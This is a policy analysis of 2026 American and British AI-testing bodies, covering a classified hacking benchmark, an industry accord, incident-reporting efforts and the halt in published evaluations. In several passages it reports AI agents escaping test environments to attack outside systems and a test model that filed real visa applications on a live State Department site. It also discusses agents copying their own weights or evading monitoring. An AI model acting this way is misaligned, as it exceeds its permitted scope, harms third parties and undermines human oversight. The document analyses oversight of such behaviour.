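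1. **Building the test.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.
2. **Designating a model.** A model that reaches a certain threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
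3. **Giving access.** Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can let the government use it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", with protections for trade secrets.
4. **Choosing the partners.** Developers and officials together select the organisations that will get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

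Under the text, the 30 days come before a covered model's release to trusted partners. Axios described them as coming before public release, which is usually later. The government would therefore see the model before the banks and utilities do, and well before the public.

Developers can refuse to take part in any of this. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. But a company can't decline the label, as Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, pointed out, because the NSA decides it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right, but the label has little effect by itself, since a developer that received it could still withhold access and release the model. The NSA would also struggle to test an unreleased model that the developer hadn't handed over. The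 label might still matter commercially if a bank heard that the NSA considered its supplier's model unusually dangerous.

The law firm Skadden thought the voluntary arrangement could become a foundation for fuller federal oversight. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Such advice can slowly turn a voluntary scheme into an expected one, though the order expressly stops short of that.

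NIST has a small part in the order. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier draft lacked the wording that sends the Commerce Department's contribution through NIST's director, so somebody evidently wanted the agency included. But NIST only advises on the benchmark and the framework, and the NSA's director need not consult it about designations. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* leaves Commerce out of the agencies responsible for the benchmark, but it also leaves out the Treasury, so little can be inferred from the omission. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, to make the final decision.

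### Which dangers the order covers

Order 14409 is narrower than the mandate Lutnick gave the centre a year earlier, which listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone culture a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

It also measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The threshold may still pick out some of the models most worth watching for misalignment, because a model that hacks well will do more damage if it ever hacks unasked. But two models with the same score could behave very differently when working unsupervised on a difficult task.

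Elsewhere in the order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to do it. The instruction fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data, but it fits less well when nobody intended the intrusion, as in the summer's incidents.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticizes section 3 in detail. Its main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts can't catch a mistake. The only public definition of a "covered frontier model" is a reference to a classified threshold. The order also contains no criteria for trusted partners, although companies with that status get early use of the most powerful models available.

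The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes two remedies. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models before the agencies decide. NIST would publish the qualifications for a trusted partner after consulting the NSA and CISA. FAS favours the research centres because they don't depend on developers' money. But they already work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the defence officials whose judgement they were checking. Because FAS wants to preserve the order's original goals, its remedies would make the test of hacking ability more trustworthy without adding a test for anything else.

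The agencies met their 60-day deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said at the start of August that they had completed the framework and were discussing what to do next. It was still voluntary, and its tests still measured offensive hacking ability. By then, AI agents had broken into real companies, which made a different problem obvious just as the government finished its new test. Given the deadline, the agencies presumably couldn't have started again in July.

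### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. A better benchmark of hacking ability would have shown that these agents were capable of an attack, but not that they would start one.

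The White House's answer was an accord that Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
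- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

The monitoring is supposed to cover the "capabilities and alignment" of models, and the companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Lutnick did not mention alignment in June 2025, but the president has now signed a document that treats it as something developers have to monitor.

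The wording is less broad than it first looks. The companies promised to monitor capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which are the three dangers on Lutnick's list. They did not promise to look for discrimination, and a model that misleads a patient about a dose is outside the listed areas. The word "like" does leave some room for other areas, and the preamble includes a more general promise that the technology should behave as intended.

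Companies will do the work instead of officials. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing, and that the companies will meet regularly to settle standards among themselves. The companies accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little unfair to the outside auditors, who could turn out to be strict, although an auditor who depends on a company for access, and probably for fees, has reason to be lenient. The accord also gives no role to the federal centre that already tests these companies' models.

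Trump himself had not become worried about AI. The Hindustan Times reported that he had repeatedly called warnings about it a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them. The accord shows what he was willing to sign, which may be a better guide to policy than what he believes, but signing it required him to give up very little.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has proposed

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders were Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the group would also include JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

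Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) describes two main tasks for the Force. It has to review how agencies learn about breaches, jailbreaks and other failures of AI systems, and recommend how the government could respond better. It also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play in overseeing it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts those days from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, so the report is due by 12 February 2027 and the final recommendations are not yet known.

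Its early work has mostly been about reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted real visa applications. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the live form on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. The episode was harmless, but the NSA's benchmark was never designed to predict such a failure, because filling in a public web form takes no hacking skill.

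The Force responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, described this as a more active stance by the administration. The "mandate" in their title may be too strong. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan cites a Bloomberg report that they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. A company that ignored the warning would risk their displeasure, which can be serious for a firm with government contracts, but it would not clearly be breaking any rule.

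At that meeting they put Michael in charge of designing a system for developers to report incidents. They also commissioned the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include much of what advocates mean by loss of control, or it could be mostly about who pays when something goes wrong.

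When the Force met on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA. Members also discussed how to let banks, energy companies and other critical businesses report attacks without fear of legal trouble. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December, so the discussion was partly about renewing its protections.

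In an interview described in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton rejected a pause in AI development and said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harms from AI. The British government gave a similar answer on bias, that other bodies can handle it. Clayton also compared AI to aviation, where America promoted both flying and safety. That is an odd comparison for a voluntary scheme, because governments regulate aircraft strictly.

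The Justice Department's task force is to be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's memorandum directs the task force to counter misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud and other unlawful conduct. Its work against fraud will protect some consumers, but only from people who break the law.

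### When the AI is the source

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, the American centre (now under its third name, CAISSI) joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The publication is the best evidence that misalignment returned to the centre's work. Its definitions matter more than the practices, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains them.

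Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, what the agencies call an "SI control incident" originates with the AI system. SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the arrangements for human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the action as instructed, and it is not the primary cause of a control incident.

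In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy feared that a security institute would look only for harms with a clear perpetrator. In this document, three agencies, two of them security agencies, defined a type of incident by its lack of a clear perpetrator. The document also covers near-misses, which had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming incidents. Its examples include hacking, unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery. The visa applications would probably count if they were judged significant enough.

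The agencies recommend mostly familiar security engineering, such as least privilege, limits on which websites agents can reach, and ways to shut agents down quickly. But they also tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses, and to watch for models that copy their own weights or run where nobody is monitoring them. Other practices include drills, severity scores, outside auditors, and a risk assessment before training starts or resumes.

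NIST had begun related work before the summer's attacks. On 14 May it held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people, which suggests it was already interested in AI misbehaviour. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that ordinary network monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent. They wanted tools that record what happens during a model's reasoning. NIST published the findings in November and plans new guidance on agents and monitoring.

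Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the summer's incidents happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted the people testing them, and that following years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. If so, the new guidance is about containment, and saying that misalignment had returned to the mandate would overstate the change.

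He is probably right about how the agents got out, but that doesn't explain why they left. In the visa case, a fault in the test environment kept the practice form from loading, but a more cautious model would have stopped and reported the fault. The October definition at least directs attention to the model's choice to continue, though it doesn't require anybody to find out why the model made that choice. The British institute went further by studying why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

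The guidance also doesn't cover models that mislead users while staying within their permissions. For example, a made-up citation probably doesn't violate a policy on task scope or undermine oversight, unless the operator has expressly forbidden it. The American mandate widened to include AI systems that exceed their instructions, but perhaps not much further.

### Whether Britain's remit changed

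Britain is a weaker test of whether a narrowed mandate can widen again, because its ministers narrowed the mandate less. Kyle had kept loss of control in the remit, so the test was whether a later minister would bring back the work on bias. There is no sign that one did, even after the institute moved to the Cabinet Office and ministers promised it more money.

A director who wanted to study bias could point to the institute's broad mission statement, but a general statement doesn't clearly override a minister's specific exclusion. Parliament hasn't changed the remit either. The widening that did occur came mostly from the staff's own research agenda and began in 2025, before the alarm over Mythos.

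### Two readings of the American revival

One can read the American events as a success for the people who would accept almost any compromise to save the centre. When opinion turned, the government already had an office with working relationships at the main developers and staff who knew how to test their models. That office co-wrote the first federal guidance on agents that disobey. On this reading, the lost year and a half was acceptable, because otherwise the government would have had only a few former officials and their files to draw on in October 2026.

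On the other reading, the centre survived but the security agencies took over the work. The NSA received the power to designate models, a Pentagon official is designing the reporting system, and an intelligence chief runs the group that will advise the president. The companies kept most of the responsibility for alignment. The centre had no permanent leader in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

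A useful way to compare the two is to ask what each new arrangement could do about an agent that breaks into someone else's system unasked:

| Arrangement in 2026 | Who does the work | Dangers covered | Use against an agent that breaks in unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 and the August framework | NSA, Treasury, CISA | Hacking ability | Identifies models that could do it, not models that would |
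| White House accord | Developers and outside auditors | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, including alignment in those areas | Should prevent it, if the developer's controls work |
| October incident practices | Developers, on advice from CAISSI, the NSA and CISA | Agents that exceed their instructions | Helps to prevent and contain it |
| The Force's reporting system | Pentagon official, with developers' cooperation | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures | Tells the government afterwards |
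| Justice Department task force | Prosecutors | Misuse and fraud | Little, unless a person intended it |

The arrangements most directly aimed at misalignment depend on developers to carry them out, while the government reserved its own testing for hacking ability. The second reading is therefore closer to the truth on the narrow question of who checks whether a frontier model is misaligned, although the centre may do more of this checking in unpublished evaluations.

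It is harder to say whether security framing caused this. A natural argument is that once officials accept AI as a matter of national security, they will give it to national security agencies rather than to a small office in a standards agency. Advocates who promoted the framing to protect that office may have helped make the case for its rivals. But the alarm of spring 2026 was about a model that could hack, and the NSA, which employs many hackers, would have had a strong claim to that work even if the centre had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

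The first reading also deserves somewhat less weight, because NIST might have produced the October guidance without the centre. The practices build on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and its standard guide to incident response, which other parts of the agency maintain. The centre probably added knowledge of how frontier models behave during training and testing. That knowledge is valuable and would have taken a while to hire for, but nobody can say how different the guidance would have been without it.

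In either case, the mandate widened because of evidence that officials could not easily dismiss. Mythos demonstrated hacking ability, and the government built a test for it. Agents then attacked outsiders without instructions, and within a few months alignment appeared in the accord and uninstructed actions in federal guidance. Lutnick had asked in 2025 for "demonstrable risks", and loss of control had become more demonstrable. His wording therefore turned out to be less of an obstacle to work on misalignment than critics could reasonably have expected.

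The same explanation doesn't work for bias, which stayed out of the mandate even though researchers have been able to demonstrate biased algorithms for years and NIST's own facial recognition tests routinely find bias. The administration regarded the subject as ideological, and more measurements were unlikely to change that. So a narrowed mandate seems to widen again more easily when officials doubted that a danger was real than when they objected to the work itself.

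This changes the earlier illustrative calculation, which used a single 20% chance that a surviving institute would regain whatever work it had lost. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that the chance is 50% for misalignment and 5% for bias. An institute with a 90% chance of surviving under the security frame would then have a 45% chance of surviving and regaining its misalignment work, and a 4.5% chance of surviving and regaining its bias work. Under its old name, it would have had a 50% chance of surviving and keeping both. For someone who cares about misalignment, the two options are close, and any misalignment work that continued quietly in the meantime would make the security frame the better one. For someone who cares about bias, the security frame is much worse, unless the administration would have stopped that work under any name.

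The gains are also easy to undo. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that policy had become less predictable because the administration was willing to change its approach quickly "if the views of the president shift again". Order 14409, the accord, the October practices and the Force all rest on executive decisions or voluntary promises. Congress could make some of this permanent, and Thallam suggests a law requiring companies to report incidents would be a plausible start.

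In December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI a national emergency and said he would revive a bill in January to create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill would require companies to suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. It would restore a broad public mandate by law, but give it to a new department rather than to the centre that people had worked to keep open.

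## Whether the testers stayed independent and open

Between April and July 2026 the American centre lost two directors, and in June White House officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Even with capable staff and a sensible list of dangers, a testing body is of little use to the public if nobody outside the government sees what it finds. The British institute, which has "Security" in its name, kept publishing through the same months, so security framing doesn't automatically lead to secrecy.

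### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had run the centre for four days in April when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March.

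Officials don't seem to have consistently barred people who recently left an AI company from judging its models, though there are reasonable arguments for doing so. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, stayed on as the centre's head of AI safety. If the feud was the real reason, Burns would probably have lost the job whatever the centre was called.

Chris Fall took over and left in July after three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August that Fall had resigned, but later in the letter cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall. The Associated Press described the departure as a resignation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since run the centre as well.

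### The halt in publication

The May announcement of the new testing agreements disappeared first. The Commerce Department deleted the page within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to hold back its model assessments while the government implemented Order 14409, but the centre kept testing internally. Hindustan Times describes what looks like a turf war. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted security to count for more in evaluations, while some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

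The reason for the halt was temporary, and the agencies finished their framework at the start of August. Yet in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstates the change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, about a week after news of the halt. Khanna quotes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 from July. But the models in these later assessments are all Chinese.

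The centre had not published an evaluation of a particular American model since late 2024, so the public's main loss in June was the prospect of seeing another.

Publishing only the results for foreign models could mislead people more than publishing nothing. A company choosing a model can read that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting to hack, but it can't read a matching report on the American alternatives. The company may conclude that the American models did better, whether or not the unpublished results show that.

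Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have narrowed. Trump's AI Action Plan told the centre to study whether the models followed Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish what it found. Khanna complained that the latest evaluations left this out. It was probably the closest thing to bias testing left in the American remit, and officials could drop it without disobeying the plan because of the words "as appropriate".

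### Questions from Congress

Objections came from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed, but wanted the agency to work alongside the centre. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He framed openness as a matter of competition with China, which suggests that security arguments can also be used against secrecy.

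Democrats asked harder questions in August. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the changes of director, the deleted page and the halt in publication. Five Democratic senators had written ten days earlier about the wider process. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their complaint about a "black-box" procedure for restricting access to models. They thought the procedure might drive customers to Chinese models.

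The administration has disclosed very little since. Democrats were still asking about the testing framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). That month Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, demanded that Lutnick and the energy secretary answer outstanding oversight requests (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, 2026, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office refused to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In November the White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

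The political theory in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* helps explain why these letters achieved so little. It sets three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe what a body does, they can make it justify itself before a competent forum, and that forum can impose consequences. The minority party can request the first two by letter but can't compel either. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January 2027, as Lau and colleagues report, and committees will be able to issue subpoenas. Subpoenas may reveal why officials stopped the reports, but they won't oblige anyone to publish the next one.

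### The line to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeats this from The Information, which cited a White House official. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his job, so White House involvement probably predates both the June order and the halt. The Associated Press later described a looser arrangement, in which officials had been asked to report informally, so the terms of the centre's link to the White House are unclear.

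The centre had meanwhile been given its third name, which had little to do with any of this. In September Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name for the same reason. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) adds that, under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technologies and the rules are unchanged. The centre's official list of duties also closely follows the one Lutnick gave it in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

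The White House link may give the centre more influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government blocked it in the spring, and that Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. It also reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Staff who work near the decision-makers might have more. A White House official gave The Information a similar reason, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Kratsios has also supported more funding. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he says the centre needs to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government, which "does require resources".

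The other reading is political interference. The Associated Press reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. The halt is also hard to explain as a favour to industry, since OpenAI was defending the centre and the push came from officials who wanted security to weigh more heavily. But one of the two men who would receive the staff's reports had reportedly told them to stop publishing. On the evidence so far, interference is the better-supported reading, though it has taken the form of a halt to publishing and personnel changes.

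Testers who depend on a patron for their standing can also lose it quickly. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for his job, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports. Davies may be better than Cairncross at judging technical findings, but it is unclear whether she would want them made public.

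### How open the British institute is

The British institute publishes its research agenda, comparisons of models and even incidents that embarrassed it, such as the hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the worst offender. It withholds sensitive methods, especially in chemistry and biology, and Kyle said the institute would share some test results only with allies.

Some of the British institute's findings reach the public through developers. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the institute had found, and none from the American centre. This reflects well on the British testers, but developers have considerable control over what goes into their own reports, and readers can't tell what they left out.

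Developers can influence the institute's own reports more subtly. They lend their models voluntarily, so a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model or ask for stricter terms. The report on Mythos 5 suggests that this doesn't stop the institute from publishing unfavorable findings. That evidence isn't conclusive, because outsiders wouldn't see a report that a company had persuaded the institute not to publish.

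The US government could also take a model away from British testers, even if its developer wanted them to have it, by imposing a restriction on foreign access that included allied governments. In 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to MeriTalk. The British institute was running Mythos 5 in late July, so any effect on its testers must have been temporary.

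### What the comparison rules out

Several things that people blame for the American centre's silence are also true of the British institute.

| Possible cause | US centre | UK institute | Enough by itself to stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security framing | Yes | Yes, and in its name | No |
| No basis in statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dependence on voluntary access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closeness to the head of government | Growing since April 2026 | Inside the prime minister's office since summer 2026 | Apparently not |
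| Small budget | Yes | No | The comparison can't tell |
| Senior officials who want publication stopped | Yes | None known | Apparently |

The British institute's leaders also have close ties to the security services. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister. Yet the British institute was not the first to become secretive, which suggests that security people don't always bring secrecy.

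The comparison can't rule out the American centre's small budget as the reason it stopped publishing evaluations, but the timing nearly does. The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, and officials told it to stop publishing weeks later, under the same annual appropriation. A lack of money limits how many reports an office can write, but it doesn't explain why finished ones go unpublished. However, a tiny office without a permanent director is presumably easier to pressure.

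Classification doesn't fully explain the halt either. The centre's official task is to lead "unclassified evaluations", and most of what it had published contained nothing secret. The classified benchmark in Order 14409 gave officials an opportunity to hold back other reports, but they still chose to do so. Security framing probably contributed by making that choice look responsible and giving a cyber director grounds to instruct a standards agency.

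Two cases can show that a condition isn't enough by itself without showing that it is harmless. British ministers could halt publication as easily as Cairncross did, because no statute stops them. They haven't wanted to, or haven't yet had a reason. The security label would give them a convenient reason if the institute published something that embarrassed the government or an important American company.

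### Proposed safeguards

The most popular proposal is to establish the American centre in law. Transformer expects this to partly insulate the centre from politics and make it harder to abolish. The law would also stop a commerce secretary from quietly deleting the duties it lists. But the centre could still be left without a director or publish nothing on its website, so Congress would have to add separate protections against both.

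Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, State or Defense, because Commerce's mission to promote growth may conflict with careful testing. A move would help if Commerce officials were softening results to please companies. It would offer little protection against what happened in 2026, when the White House removed Burns and halted the reports, because the White House can give orders to any department. The centre would probably publish less under Defense.

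Outside assessors would address mistakes and conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists compares its plan for federally funded research centres to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, because cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres could catch an error in the NSA's judgement, but the test they were checking would be classified, so they couldn't tell the public much about it.

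The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by the centre, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. The Associated Press points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can currently limit private evaluators' access or do without them. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. The draft would at least let the government decide who is competent to evaluate.

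Only a duty to publish would deal directly with the June halt. Budd's request that officials allow publication "to the extent possible" is the mildest version of such a duty, and it leaves the decision with the people who stopped the reports. A firmer rule could set a deadline for an unclassified summary and require anyone who withholds it to tell Congress why. The five senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, and that format would suit evaluations too.

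The federal road safety agency is a partial example for AI testers, because it crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Crash test results don't teach anyone how to cause an accident, but a full account of how testers defeated an AI model's safeguards might help a criminal. Testers can still publish a useful summary. The published finding on Kimi K3, for example, was that its safeguards had failed to prevent attempted hacking, and it didn't include instructions for making the model hack.

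A duty to publish would work less well while access remains voluntary, because a developer that expects an embarrassing summary may decline to submit its model. Congress could avoid this by making access compulsory, or by requiring the centre to name developers that refuse.
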